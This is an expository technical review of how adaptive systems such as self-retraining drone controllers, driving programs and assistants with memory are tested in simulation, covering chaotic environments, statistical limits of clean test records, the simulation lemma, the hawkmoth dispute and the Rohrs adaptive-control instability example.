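# Testing adaptive AI in simulation before deployment, in stable and chaotic environments

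## Adaptive systems, simulators, and stable and chaotic environments

An adaptive system is one whose behaviour changes while people use it. Some drone controllers, driving programs and AI assistants are adaptive, so what they do next month depends partly on what they encounter this month. Before engineers release such a system, they usually run it in a simulator, a program that stands in for the real environment and responds to the system's actions, because a crash there does no harm and a thousand runs cost little. This method suits a machine that stays the same after release, but an adaptive system can become different from the version that passed the test, in ways that depend on surroundings the testers may never have tried.

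Pan, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Learning on the Fly*, built a controller for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that retrains itself in flight. Its policy (the rule for choosing its next action from what it observes) is a small neural network, first trained on a crude model of flight that treats the drone as a point mass. Three processes then run in parallel during flight. The first sends the drone commands 50 times a second and logs what happens. The second fits a set of networks, every three seconds, to the difference between the acceleration the crude model predicts and the drone's actual acceleration. The third adds this correction to the model and, every five seconds, trains the policy a little further in the improved simulation.

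For the main test, the team used a more realistic simulator and applied a constant push of 2 m/s² along each axis. The policy settled 1.228 m from its target hover point without the updates and 0.105 m away with them.

Testing only the policy loaded at take-off would measure a controller that exists for about five seconds. Testing a copy taken after half a minute is not much better, because the policy has by then adapted to one particular push. In another run, the team reversed a weaker push every 15 seconds, and the drone needed up to two updates to catch up each time, which can take ten of those 15 seconds. The policy also determines where the drone flies, the flight supplies the data, and the data shape the next policy. Pan and colleagues name this coupling as a limitation, because noise or bias in the learned correction can affect everything downstream of it. Tests of a fixed copy of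 the policy cannot exercise this feedback loop.

In *Towards Systematic Testing of Complex Interacting Systems*, Schumann and Taramarcaz contrast adaptive systems with conventional programs, which start each job from the same initial state, so that a tester can list or sample the possible inputs and see where each one leads. An adaptive system never returns to its initial state. Its reaction to an input depends on what it received and did before, so testers have to test sequences of inputs, and the possible sequences are endless. Testing can show that the system behaved acceptably along many finite sequences, but it cannot rule out a sequence along which the system adapts badly. They note that the unpredictability is partly due to missing records, since the system counts as deterministic again given its whole history. Their own test framework still examined each state in isolation when they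 described it, which they list as a significant limitation.

### Four ways of adapting

Systems adapt by quite different mechanisms, and a tester needs to know which of them is at work.

In online parameter updating, the system changes its own parameters as it runs. The drone above adapts a whole policy network, but other designs adapt far fewer parameters. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, trained a network on 12 minutes of flight data from six steady winds and then kept it fixed. In the air, the controller adjusts only a small set of coefficients that combine the network's outputs. The drone in *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026) adapts 100 parameters, about 1% of its network's weights. Designs also differ in when learning begins. In the wind experiments of *Neural Barriers*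 (2026), one version of the controller flew without adaptation until it had 500 samples, about 4.2 seconds of flight, and another until it had 2,400, or 20 seconds.

A system with stored memory writes records and reads them back later, while its parameters stay fixed. For example, a language-model assistant may save notes about a user's projects between sessions. It can then answer the same question differently in March and in June, even though the model has not changed. The object to test is therefore the model together with its stored records, which differ between users.

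Under periodic retraining, the developer collects data from use, trains a new version and replaces the old one. The system stays fixed between updates, so a team can at least test each version before releasing it. But retraining is too slow to help with a sudden change such as a gust of wind. Pan and colleagues mention a project that needed 75 minutes of real-world data collection.

Behaviour can also change with context while every weight stays fixed. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained a network of only 2,084 parameters to fly almost any quadrotor. They first produced 1,000 separate policies, each for a different simulated drone, and then trained the small network to imitate them all. The network carries a hidden state, a short list of numbers, from each moment to the next, and those numbers soon come to reflect the drone it is flying. A linear formula recovered the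 drone's thrust-to-weight ratio from the hidden state alone, with an R² of 0.949 (1 would be perfect). With the same weights, the network flew ten real drones weighing between 32 g and 2.4 kg. Unlike stored memory, which survives a restart, the hidden state resets when a pilot activates the policy, and the information in it is lost.

A product can combine these mechanisms. For example, an assistant may adapt to the current conversation, keep notes between conversations, and receive a retrained model every few months.

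### What a simulator contains

A simulator needs a model of the environment (such as gravity, drag and rotor thrust for a drone), a model of the sensors through which the system perceives that environment, and, if the system shares its surroundings, a model of the other actors, such as drivers and pedestrians. Differences between simulated and real behaviour are called the sim-to-real gap, and inaccurate physics is not always the main cause. Eschmann and colleagues traced a large part of the gap for their drones to delays in the software and state estimation around the policy. Some of the real drones bobbed slowly up and down. The team suspected a late velocity signal, and reproduced the bobbing in simulation by delaying that signal by 10 to 30 milliseconds.

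Simulated tests also differ in whether the system's actions affect what it observes next. In replay, which the driving literature calls open-loop evaluation, the tester feeds the system a fixed recording, such as the camera images from a human's drive, and typically scores the system's proposed path by its distance from the human's path. The proposed path doesn't change the next image. In closed-loop simulation, the simulator carries out the system's action and generates the next observation from the car's new position. A small steering error then puts the car somewhere the human never was, and the system has to steer from there.

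Replay and closed-loop simulation often disagree. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, attributes this to their structure. Replay scores a system in situations that an expert got into, while closed-loop simulation scores it in situations that its own actions led to. Replay often penalises sensible alternatives to what the expert did, and it typically leaves out the reactions of other road users. Closed-loop scores depend on details of the simulator and the vehicle's controller that may not appear in a recording. *WorkIng* (2026) tested two driving programs in simulated highway work zones. Their overall closed-loop scores differed by only 0.02, but these scores did not show a trade-off between progress along the route and safety. Replay could not have revealed this trade-off either, because the recording fixes how far the car travels.

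Replay still has some value. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes a finding by Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, that within one family of network designs, replay error and closed-loop failure rates followed a power law as developers added data and computing. The relation did not hold across different designs. A team comparing successive versions of one design can therefore learn more from replay than a buyer comparing rival products.

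*DriveE2E* (2025) is a hybrid that simulates what the tested car observes but moves the other cars along recorded tracks, so they do not react to the tested car. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) defends this choice for tests, arguing that if the other cars reacted, the results would mix the quality of the tested system with the quality of the model driving those cars. *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a drawback of fixing the other cars' moves in a script. If the tested car brakes early, the dangerous encounter the script was meant to produce may never happen, and the car then passes without having faced it. The paper proposes adjusting the other cars throughout the run, and scoring whether the encounter occurred separately from how the tested car handled it.

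The argument for closed-loop testing is even stronger for a system that learns in use. *CriticalScenes* (2026) points out that replay metrics miss the feedback between a planner's actions and the scene. An online learner trains on that feedback, so on a recording it would learn from the consequences of another driver's actions instead of its own.

### Stable, volatile and chaotic environments

In a stable environment, small differences between two runs shrink or stay small. In a volatile environment, the rules or conditions change during use, by slow drift or sudden shock. In a chaotic environment, in the technical sense, small differences grow exponentially even if the rules never change. Strictly, stability is a property of the system and its environment together. A quadrotor tumbles without control, but under a good controller small errors die out, and learning can either improve or undo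 that stability.

How much conditions change can matter more than how severe they are. O'Connell and colleagues flew a drone around a figure-eight in a wind tunnel and measured its average distance from the intended path.

| Wind | Conventional controller | Neural-Fly (adaptive) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, 8.5 m/s | 14.7 cm | 5.3 cm |
| Steady, 12.1 m/s | 21.6 cm | 8.7 cm |
| Swinging between 6.1 and 10.9 m/s | 28.2 cm | 6.9 cm |

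The conventional controller, which corrects for accumulated error only slowly, did worse in the swinging wind than in a steady wind that was stronger throughout, whereas the adaptive controller did worse in the steady wind. The worst case for one controller may therefore not be the worst case for another, and a tester who ranked the conditions by wind speed would have misidentified the worst case for the conventional controller.

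Chaos needs a cleaner example, and the logistic map is the standard one. Take a number x between 0 and 1 (biologists read it as a population, relative to the largest possible) and compute its next value by

x′ = r x (1 − x)

where r is a fixed growth rate. Set r = 2.8. Every start strictly between 0 and 1 leads to the same place, the value at which x′ equals x. That value is 1 − 1/r, or about 0.643. The slope of the formula there, r(1 − 2x), is −0.8, so a small error changes sign and shrinks to 0.8 of its size at each step. After 20 steps about 1% of it is left.

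At r = 4, the formula still contains nothing random. If x is written as sin²θ, one step gives 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle and any error in it. The error in x grows unevenly, because a single step almost eliminates it near x = 0.5 but almost quadruples it near 0 or 1. Over a long run, the growth averages a doubling per step until the error is as large as the range of x and can grow no further. *Visual Analysis of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2016) plots the same contrast between stable and chaotic behaviour at nearby values of r. At r = 2.7, runs starting at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 converge on one value, while at r = 3.9, runs that start almost together diverge.

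The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the long-run average of the natural logarithm of the factor by which a tiny error grows in one step. For the logistic map, this is the average of ln|r(1 − 2x)|, which is ln 0.8, or −0.22, at r = 2.8 and ln 2, or 0.69, at r = 4. When the exponent is negative, runs lose all trace of where they started. A positive exponent usually indicates chaos if the system's values stay within bounds. *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics* (2016) gives the same ln 2 for the Bernoulli shift, which doubles a number and drops the whole part, and is another form of the angle-doubling above.

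An initial error δ₀ grows roughly as δ₀ multiplied by e to the power λt. Set this equal to the largest tolerable error, Δ, solve for t, and the result is the predictability horizon, in the form that Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, give it:

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

For r = 4, a tolerance of 0.1, and a starting value accurate to one millionth, the horizon T is ln(100,000) divided by ln 2, or about 17 steps. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more accurately extends T to about 27 steps, and each further thousandfold improvement adds about ten more. Halving λ, by contrast, would double the horizon.

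Rounding inside the computer also counts as an initial error. Double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, enough for roughly 50 steps of this map. After that, two programs that do the same sums in a different order can disagree completely. *Visual Analysis of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* recounts how the meteorologist Edward Lorenz came upon chaos through such a rounding error. Testers often repeat a run by reusing its seed, the number that fixes a simulator's random choices, but a chaotic run may not repeat on a different machine even with the same seed. Eschmann and colleagues' training runs did repeat exactly, but they specify that this holds on the same computer.

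The formula for T is an idealisation. Boffetta and colleagues define the exponent for infinitely small errors and infinitely long runs, and they spend much of their review on what changes when neither condition holds. Over a short stretch, a chaotic system can be much more or less predictable than T suggests. They also note that nobody knows the rules of a real system exactly, an obstacle that better measurement doesn't remove. A simulator's rules always differ slightly from the world's, so in a chaotic environment its runs would diverge from reality even if they started from exactly the right state.

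An environment can be both volatile and chaotic. As its parameter r drifts upward from 2.8, the logistic map first settles on a single value, then alternates between two once r passes 3, and is chaotic by the time r reaches 4, though its formula stays the same. Adaptive systems can also be part of each other's changing environment. In *Prediction and Adaptation in an Evolving Chaotic Environment*, Hübler and Pines (1993) simulated adaptive predictors that responded to a chaotic environment and to each other.

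### Frozen tests and learning tests

An adaptive system can be tested with adaptation switched off (a frozen test) or left on (a learning test). The frozen test measures one version of the system and is easier to repeat and compare. The learning test measures the procedure that produces versions, on one particular stream of experience. Running both on the same task isolates the effect of learning. For example, in *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control*, a real drone with 35% extra mass tracked its position better with adaptation on than with it off, by 21% on a figure-eight and 26% on a circle.

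How a tester turns adaptation off depends on the mechanism. For online updates, the tester stops the updates. For stored memory, the tester has to fix the contents of the store and decide whose contents to use. Periodic retraining allows a frozen test at each release, but the retraining process needs its own learning test over several releases. With a network like RAPTOR, freezing the weights has no effect because they don't change during flight, and fixing the hidden state would disable the mechanism that lets it fly. Any realistic test of it is therefore a learning test, and the length of the run matters. Eschmann and colleagues trained on five-second sequences, then tested flights of 50 seconds and flights that lasted until the battery ran out.

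It is easy to score a learning system too generously by leaving out the time it spends learning. Pan and colleagues report hovering errors only for after the drone had settled, which took the adapting version around 30 seconds, and their path-following scores cover only the last ten seconds of each minute. These figures fairly measure performance after learning, but for a drone flying beside a wall, how far it strays while learning matters more.

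The learning rule's settings are also part of what is being tested. *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control* (2026) uses a lower online learning rate on the real drone than in simulation, to avoid aggressive behaviour. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the learner that flew was slightly different from the one tested in simulation.

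DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began a programme on lifelong learning in 2018 that needed a common way to run such tests. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) describes how the programme evaluated five systems, each in its own simulated world, including a driving simulator and the strategy game StarCraft 2. Each system went through several "lifetimes", sequences of tasks in varying order, with blocks of learning and blocks of evaluation. *L2Explorer* (2022), which presents one of the five worlds, lists the measures calculated from those blocks. They include how well a system maintains its performance on an old task after learning new ones (a collapse is called catastrophic forgetting), whether learning one task helps with another, and how the system compares with an expert trained on a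 single task. Baker and colleagues concluded early on that no single measure would be enough. A test at the end of a lifetime, with learning switched off, can show that a system has lost a skill, but scores taken during the lifetime are needed to find out which new task displaced it.

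## What a set of simulated runs can and cannot prove

Any score from a simulated test comes from a limited number of runs in a simulator that differs slightly from the real world. Statisticians can calculate what those runs prove. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains policies by trial and reward, have calculated how far small simulator errors can distort the results. They have proved less about chaotic environments, where small errors grow, and disagree more about them.

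### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system passes n simulated runs without a failure. Let p be its chance of failing in any one run. If the runs are independent and p is the same in all of them, the chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls as p rises, and the tester looks for the value of p at which it has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 1,000 runs with no failure, a tester can put the failure rate below 3 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. The 95% means that if the true rate were 3 in 1,000 or higher, 1,000 runs would pass without a failure at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that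 this system has a 95% chance of being that safe, which would also depend on what the tester knew beforehand.

The rule is well known in medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who have not yet had an adverse event with a procedure, and limited it to n above 30. The rule gives 10% at n = 30, where the exact calculation gives 9.5%, and 30% at n = 10, where the exact calculation gives 26%.

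*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same formula to driverless cars, treating each mile as a run. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a developer would need about 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. If the rate were close to the human one, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars do no worse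 on injuries.

A computer cluster running 10,000 simulated cars at the same speed would cover 275 million miles in under seven weeks, and methods that steer a simulator towards failures need even fewer runs. But the formula then gives an upper limit on the failure rate only inside the simulator, for the mix of roads, weather and traffic the tester chose.

The figure 3/n is an upper limit, but it is easy to misuse as an estimate. Suppose an old version of a system failed once in 1,000 runs and a new version never failed in 1,000. A team that compares the old version's observed rate, 0.1%, with the new version's limit from the rule of three, 0.3%, will rank the new version as three times worse even though it never failed. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods this way, and adds that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism. For example,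 if ten components each pass 1,000 independent runs, adding their limits gives 3%. But the chance that all ten have clean records depends on the sum of their failure rates, and applying the rule of three to all ten together puts that sum below 0.3%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends carrying the full range of uncertainty through a calculation, along with what the tester already knew, because cautious upper limits can lead to worse decisions later.

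### Clean records of a system that learns

The derivation multiplies (1 − p) by itself n times, which is valid only if p stays the same and no run affects another. A frozen test can meet both conditions. In a learning test, the system carries what it learned in one run into the next, so each run has its own failure rate. The same algebra then limits only the average of these rates over the n runs, to about 3/n. Most of that average comes from earlier versions of the system that no longer exist, and the record would not show a dangerous habit the system picked up in its last run.

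Software updates have the same effect on road testing. Suppose Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars receive a new version every month. They drive about 1.8 million miles between updates, and a month without a death shows only that the current version's fatality rate is below about 164 per 100 million miles, which is about 150 times the human rate. To count the earlier months as well, the developer has to argue that the update did not make the cars more dangerous, and the mileage doesn't support that argument. The cars also share any fault in the update, so one that appears in a single car in fog is likely to appear in the others in the same fog.

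A tester can restore the assumptions by counting a whole lifetime as one run. Each run starts with a fresh copy of the system, exactly as users would receive it. The copy learns for as long as a real one would, and the tester records whether it ever fails. The lifetimes are independent because each has new random conditions, and the learning procedure stays the same throughout. Three thousand lifetimes without a failure put the chance of failure below 1 in 1,000 per lifetime. That many lifetimes take 50 hours of simulated flying for a drone that starts learning afresh on every one-minute flight, but 1,500 years of simulated use for an assistant that accumulates notes over six months.

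### When the simulator is slightly wrong

To apply a simulated result to the real world, the tester needs to know how much a small error in the simulator can change a score. The standard way to bound this change is the simulation lemma. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* as a step towards an algorithm that learns its own model of an unknown environment.

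Kearns and Singh describe the environment as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action and collects a reward, and the environment moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Their lemma applies to a model whose transition probabilities and average rewards are all within α of the true values. A policy's return over T steps in that model is within a chosen tolerance of its real return if α is no larger than roughly (tolerance ÷ NTG)², where N is the number of states and G is the largest possible return. Halving the tolerance therefore requires a model four times as accurate. An algorithm that has to estimate the probabilities from experience also requires sixteen times as many visits to each state. Kearns and Singh's algorithm relies on its model only for states it has visited often enough, and treats all the others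 as a single unknown state.

Later authors removed the number of states from the formula by measuring the error differently. With rewards between 0 and 1, the usual modern form is

|V_sim(s) − V_real(s)| ≤ ρ/(1 − γ) + γε/(1 − γ)²

- V_real(s) and V_sim(s) are the values of state s, meaning the total discounted reward that one fixed policy can expect from s onwards, in the real environment and in the simulator.
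- γ is the discount factor, a number below 1. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as a reward now, so no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ).
- ρ is the largest error in the simulator's expected reward for any state.
- ε is the largest transition error, in total variation: the biggest difference between the simulated and the real probability of landing in any given set of next states.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) includes a short proof of the lemma (its measure of transition error is twice the total variation). The value of a state is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Let D be the largest difference between simulated and real values in any state. The immediate reward can be wrong by up to ρ. The simulator can assign a share of up to ε of the probability to the wrong next states, which adds at most γε/(1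 − γ) because values differ by at most 1/(1 − γ). The simulated value of the next state can be wrong by up to D, which adds at most γD. So D ≤ ρ + γε/(1 − γ) + γD, and solving for D gives the lemma.

If γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100. With exactly correct rewards and a transition error of 0.001, the formula gives 0.99 × 0.001 ÷ 0.0001, or 9.9. A simulator that misplaces a thousandth of the probability at each step can therefore give a value for a policy that is wrong by up to 9.9 points out of 100. An error of 0.001 in the rewards would add at most 0.1 points. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) draws the same contrast, explaining that the effect of transition errors grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), because an error in one transition also affects the rewards that come after it.

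Lobel and Parr showed that the classic formula overstates the possible error when per-step errors are large or horizons are long. The formula adds a further share ε of misplaced probability at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 1. They instead tracked the overlap between the simulated and real distributions of states, which is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ after t steps. This gives a smaller upper limit on the error, and no tighter limit is possible. The table compares the two formulas for a simulator with perfect rewards.

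| Transition error ε | Discount γ | Highest possible value | Classic limit | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 1,000 | 999 | 500 |

To prove that their limit is the best possible, Lobel and Parr constructed a pair of environments that reaches it. In the first, the system stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. The second is identical except that at each step the system has a chance ε of slipping permanently into a state that gives no reward. Suppose the simulator is the first environment and the real world is the second, perhaps because the programmers left out a rare kind of crash. With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the simulated value is 100 and the real value is 91. A million simulated runs would all finish without a crash, and the rule of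 three would put the failure rate below 3 in a million, but only because the simulator cannot produce the crash.

Most simulators should do better than this worst case. Jamieson, in lecture slides for a course on statistical reinforcement learning, gives an exact formula for the value error rather than a bound. It adds up the one-step errors, weighting each by how often the policy visits the affected state in the simulator and by how much the misplaced probability matters to the real value. Errors in states that the policy never reaches don't add to the total, so a drone simulator with poor aerodynamics at high speed may be good enough for testing a policy that hovers.

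The formula holds for a stationary policy, one that follows the same rule at every step, but an adaptive system changes its rule and may start to visit states where the simulator is inaccurate. The survey gives a second version of the lemma for simulators built from data, with an added term for how far the tested policy departs from the one that collected the data. Each update to the system can increase that term. In this version, the simulator's own error still compounds with the square of the effective horizon, which the survey gives as the reason some researchers who train policies in learned simulators limit their simulated runs to fewer than about ten steps.

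An adaptive system does fit the lemma if the tester counts its parameters and memory as part of the state, because the environment and learner together then follow one unchanging rule. But the test has to last long enough for learning to matter, and model errors have a larger effect over longer horizons. The last row of the table shows that with an effective horizon of 1,000 steps, a transition error of 0.001 can throw off the estimated value by half of the highest possible value. A drone that sends 50 commands a second and retrains every five seconds updates only four times in those 1,000 steps.

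Comparisons between versions can tolerate more error than absolute scores can. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) analyses agents that choose among candidate actions by simulating where each would lead. If every predicted value is within some error of the truth, the agent's choice is at most twice that error worse than the best candidate, and a candidate that is best by more than twice the error is always chosen. In the worked case above, one version would have to be more than 18 points better for this bound to guarantee that the simulator ranks it first. The paper also considers a model that predicts the final reward directly, which avoids error building up over simulated steps but does not show the steps in between. For full simulation, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that further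 improvement has to come from how developers train the simulator, because tighter analysis can add little.

### Single runs and averages

Total variation is a strict measure for simulators of moving bodies. If the real drone is at exactly 2.000 m and the simulated one at 2.001 m, the two predictions have no outcome in common, so the transition error is 1, the largest possible, and the lemma proves nothing. The distance between the simulated and real positions is a more useful measure here. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by a factor K and adds a new error e. After t steps the error has reached e(Kᵗ − 1)/(K − 1). With K = 0.8, the factor for the logistic map when it settles on a single value, this never exceeds 5e. With K = 2, the map's average growth in its chaotic state at r = 4, it is 1,023e after ten steps. A simulator's small errors therefore stay small in a stable environment,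 but in a chaotic one they soon grow so large that the simulator no longer predicts the real run.

Averages over many runs can still be predictable when individual runs are not. At r = 4 the logistic map doubles an angle at each step, so a cluster of nearly identical starting points, wherever it is, spreads out until it covers all angles evenly. This even spread implies that x averages 0.5 and is below 0.1 about 20% of the time. If the starting point is known only to a millionth, nobody can tell whether x will be below 0.1 at step 60 of a particular run, but it will be in about 200 of 1,000 runs. Climate can similarly be predicted further ahead than weather. For a test in a chaotic environment, it is therefore useful to ask how often the system fails across many runs, and the rule of three applies to this kind of question.

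For a system that learns, the average over many runs can differ from the average over one long run. Early experience may lead the system to settle into one of several lasting patterns of behavior, and a single run, however long, shows only the pattern that developed in that run.

Chaos also weakens a common way of reducing the number of runs needed. To compare two versions of a system, testers often give both the same seed, so that they face the same gusts or traffic and luck affects both scores alike. If each version's score has variance σ² and the paired scores have correlation c, the difference between them has variance 2σ²(1 − c). At c = 0.9, the tester needs only a tenth of the runs that separate seeds would require. But in a chaotic environment, small differences in how the two versions act grow over time. Past the predictability horizon, their runs have no more in common than runs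 with different seeds, so c is close to zero and sharing a seed barely reduces the number of runs needed.

The two versions can also end up using the same random numbers for different things. If one version brakes early and the simulator creates one fewer pedestrian, the number that would have set that pedestrian's speed may set the next car's instead. A tester can keep most of the benefit of shared random numbers by restarting both versions from the same saved state and comparing short stretches. This works for an emergency stop, but it can't measure effects that take longer than the stretch to appear, such as slow learning.

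### The hawkmoth dispute

Averages from a simulator are useful only if they resemble the averages in the real world, and even a small model error can make them misleading. In the logistic map at r = 3.83, almost every run eventually settles into a cycle of three values, about 0.156, 0.505 and 0.957. At r = 3.82, the map is chaotic and its value x ranges from about 0.16 to 0.96. Starting from the same x, the two maps differ by at most 0.0025 after one step. If the simulator uses 3.83, the real system follows 3.82, and a failure occurs whenever x falls between 0.2 and 0.45, then the real system fails repeatedly, but the simulated runs never fail once they have settled, however many the tester adds.

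Some philosophers and statisticians consider this kind of sensitivity a general problem for prediction and call it the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect, in which a tiny difference in the starting point changes the outcome. Thompson and Smith, in *Consequences of the Hawkmoth Effect*, define it as sensitivity to the mathematical structure of a model. Even if a model's equations are arbitrarily close to the correct ones, its results may not be close to the right ones.

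*Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) uses a thought experiment to show how a small error in a model can ruin its forecasts of a chaotic system. An apprentice models the fish in a pond with the logistic map at r = 4, while the true rule has a small extra term that shifts each step by at most 0.005. Both rules start from the same cluster of 1,024 points, which represents uncertainty about the present number of fish. The two forecasts overlap fairly well after two and four steps, but after eight they are almost completely separate, so the apprentice gives high probability to outcomes that don't happen. Across 2,048 different starting clusters, the apprentice's eight-step forecast agreed with the true one in only about a quarter of cases, and in almost half it was about as far off as in the first example.

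Even the four-step forecasts were not good enough to bet on. The team had the apprentice open a casino that used these forecasts to set its odds. The gamblers knew no more than he did, and each round they staked a tenth of their money on events in a given range of odds. Most casinos that started with £1 million went bankrupt after a few rounds, and none lasted beyond 40. An apprentice with the correct rule but imprecise measurements would have had reliable probabilities throughout. Frigg and colleagues conclude that model error is a worse problem than chaos, because a forecaster can deal with chaos by switching to probabilities but has no comparable remedy for a wrong model.

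Much of this result follows from ordinary error growth. An error of 0.005 per step that doubles each time reaches 0.075 after four steps and would exceed the whole range of x after eight, which is when the forecasts diverge. A sufficiently accurate simulator can therefore forecast any fixed number of steps, but in a chaotic environment where errors double at each step, every ten additional steps require about a thousand times more accuracy. The pond is also a poor example of long-run averages going wrong, because by steps 16 and 32 both forecasts had spread out towards the long-run distribution and looked similar again. Frigg and colleagues report this and caution that similar rules can have different long-run distributions, and the maps at 3.82 and 3.83 do.

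Researchers still dispute how common such cases are. Frigg and colleagues point to theorems on structural stability, the property that a system's paths change only slightly when its equations do. Mathematicians have proved that in higher dimensions, some systems cannot be approximated by any structurally stable system. Frigg and colleagues therefore want modellers to show that their model is stable before using it to predict, though they concede that they know of no rigorous proof that model error makes probability forecasts diverge in general. In *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017), Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg reply that the general mathematical argument is unconvincing, though model error does seem to destroy forecasting skill faster than chaos in some cases. Bschir and Braunack-Mayer, in the 2018 conference paper *Predicting under Structural Uncertainty*, object that statisticians have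 many tools for handling doubt about a model's form, but accept that the problem is serious for climate models. Frigg and Smith reject the criticisms by Winsberg and his co-authors in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (2022).

The critics seem to have the stronger general argument. Structural stability is a much stricter property than a tester needs, since a system can lack it because of changes that barely affect its failure rate over a ten-minute run. But a tester does not know in advance whether small errors in a particular simulator will greatly change the failure rate. Rerunning the test with slightly different settings is a partial check. In the example above, trying r = 3.81, 3.82 and 3.84 alongside 3.83 would have revealed the problem. As Frigg and colleagues point out, this check cannot find an error in the form of the equations, because then no choice of settings gives the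 true rule.

Comparing simulated runs with real outcomes is a stronger check when there are enough real outcomes. *Escape from model land* calls such tasks "weather-like", because a forecaster who issues a prediction every day soon finds out how good the predictions are. Hovering a drone is weather-like, but fatal crashes that happen once in 100 million miles are too rare for this kind of check. If a system keeps learning, even frequent comparisons go out of date, because they tested the simulator in situations that an earlier version of the system got into.

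## How learning can make a system unstable

The logistic map at r = 4 is chaotic by itself, but a system can also become unstable through its own learning, even in a steady, simple environment. The best-studied examples come from adaptive control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers that tune themselves as they run.

### The Rohrs counterexample

A model-reference adaptive controller contains a formula for how a machine ought to respond to commands. It compares the machine's output with the formula's output and adjusts its own gains, the numbers by which it multiplies its input signals, until the two agree. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested such a controller on a very simple machine. Its designer believes that the output y follows

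dy/dt = −y + 2u

where u is the control signal. The desired output m follows dm/dt = −3m + 3r, where r is the command, so the machine should respond three times as fast as it does by itself. The controller applies

u = pr + qy

with a command gain p and a feedback gain q. If p were 1.5 and q were −1, the machine would match the desired response exactly. The controller doesn't know these values. It starts with p = 1.14 and q = −0.65, and changes each gain in proportion to the error, e = y − m, times the signal which that gain multiplies:

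dp/dt = −er and dq/dt = −ey

The proof that this works uses the sum of half the squared error, e²/2, and the squared distance of each gain from its ideal value. Under the designer's equations this sum changes at the rate −3e², so it cannot grow, and the error and the gains stay bounded. Several groups published proofs for controllers of this type in the late 1970s, all assuming that the designer knows the machine's relative degree, which is roughly the number of lags between the control signal and the output.

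The simulated machine had two more lags than the designer assumed, written in engineers' notation as 229/(s² + 30s + 229). Together they pass slow signals almost unchanged and settle in a fraction of a second, while the rest of the machine takes several seconds. Designers routinely leave out such fast dynamics, and Rohrs and colleagues note that every physical system has some.

With the omitted part included, a sine wave at 16.1 radians per second (about 2.6 cycles a second) comes out half a cycle late, so a correction meant to reduce the error increases it. When the team used the command r = 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t, the swings in the output and the gains grew steadily at first and then explosively, within about 20 seconds. A slightly larger sine wave at 8 radians per second, which comes out a little over a third of a cycle late, caused no instability. When the first run began to diverge, the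 gains were still well inside the stable range given by a linear analysis. The run diverged because the gains kept changing, so the system would probably have passed a test with the gains frozen at those values.

A designer can restrict the commands but not the disturbances. In another run, the team set the command to zero and added a constant disturbance of 3 to the output. The desired output is then zero, so the error equals the measured output. The feedback gain q falls at a rate equal to the error squared, so it can never rise. The measured error is close to 3/(1 − 2q), so it shrinks as q falls, from 1.3 at the start to 0.09 when q reaches −17. In the designer's equations, lowering q further would keep reducing the error. But the real machine becomes unstable when q reaches about −17, which takes about 800 seconds. The simulation showed the same pattern, and its output seemed to have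 settled long before the system became unstable.

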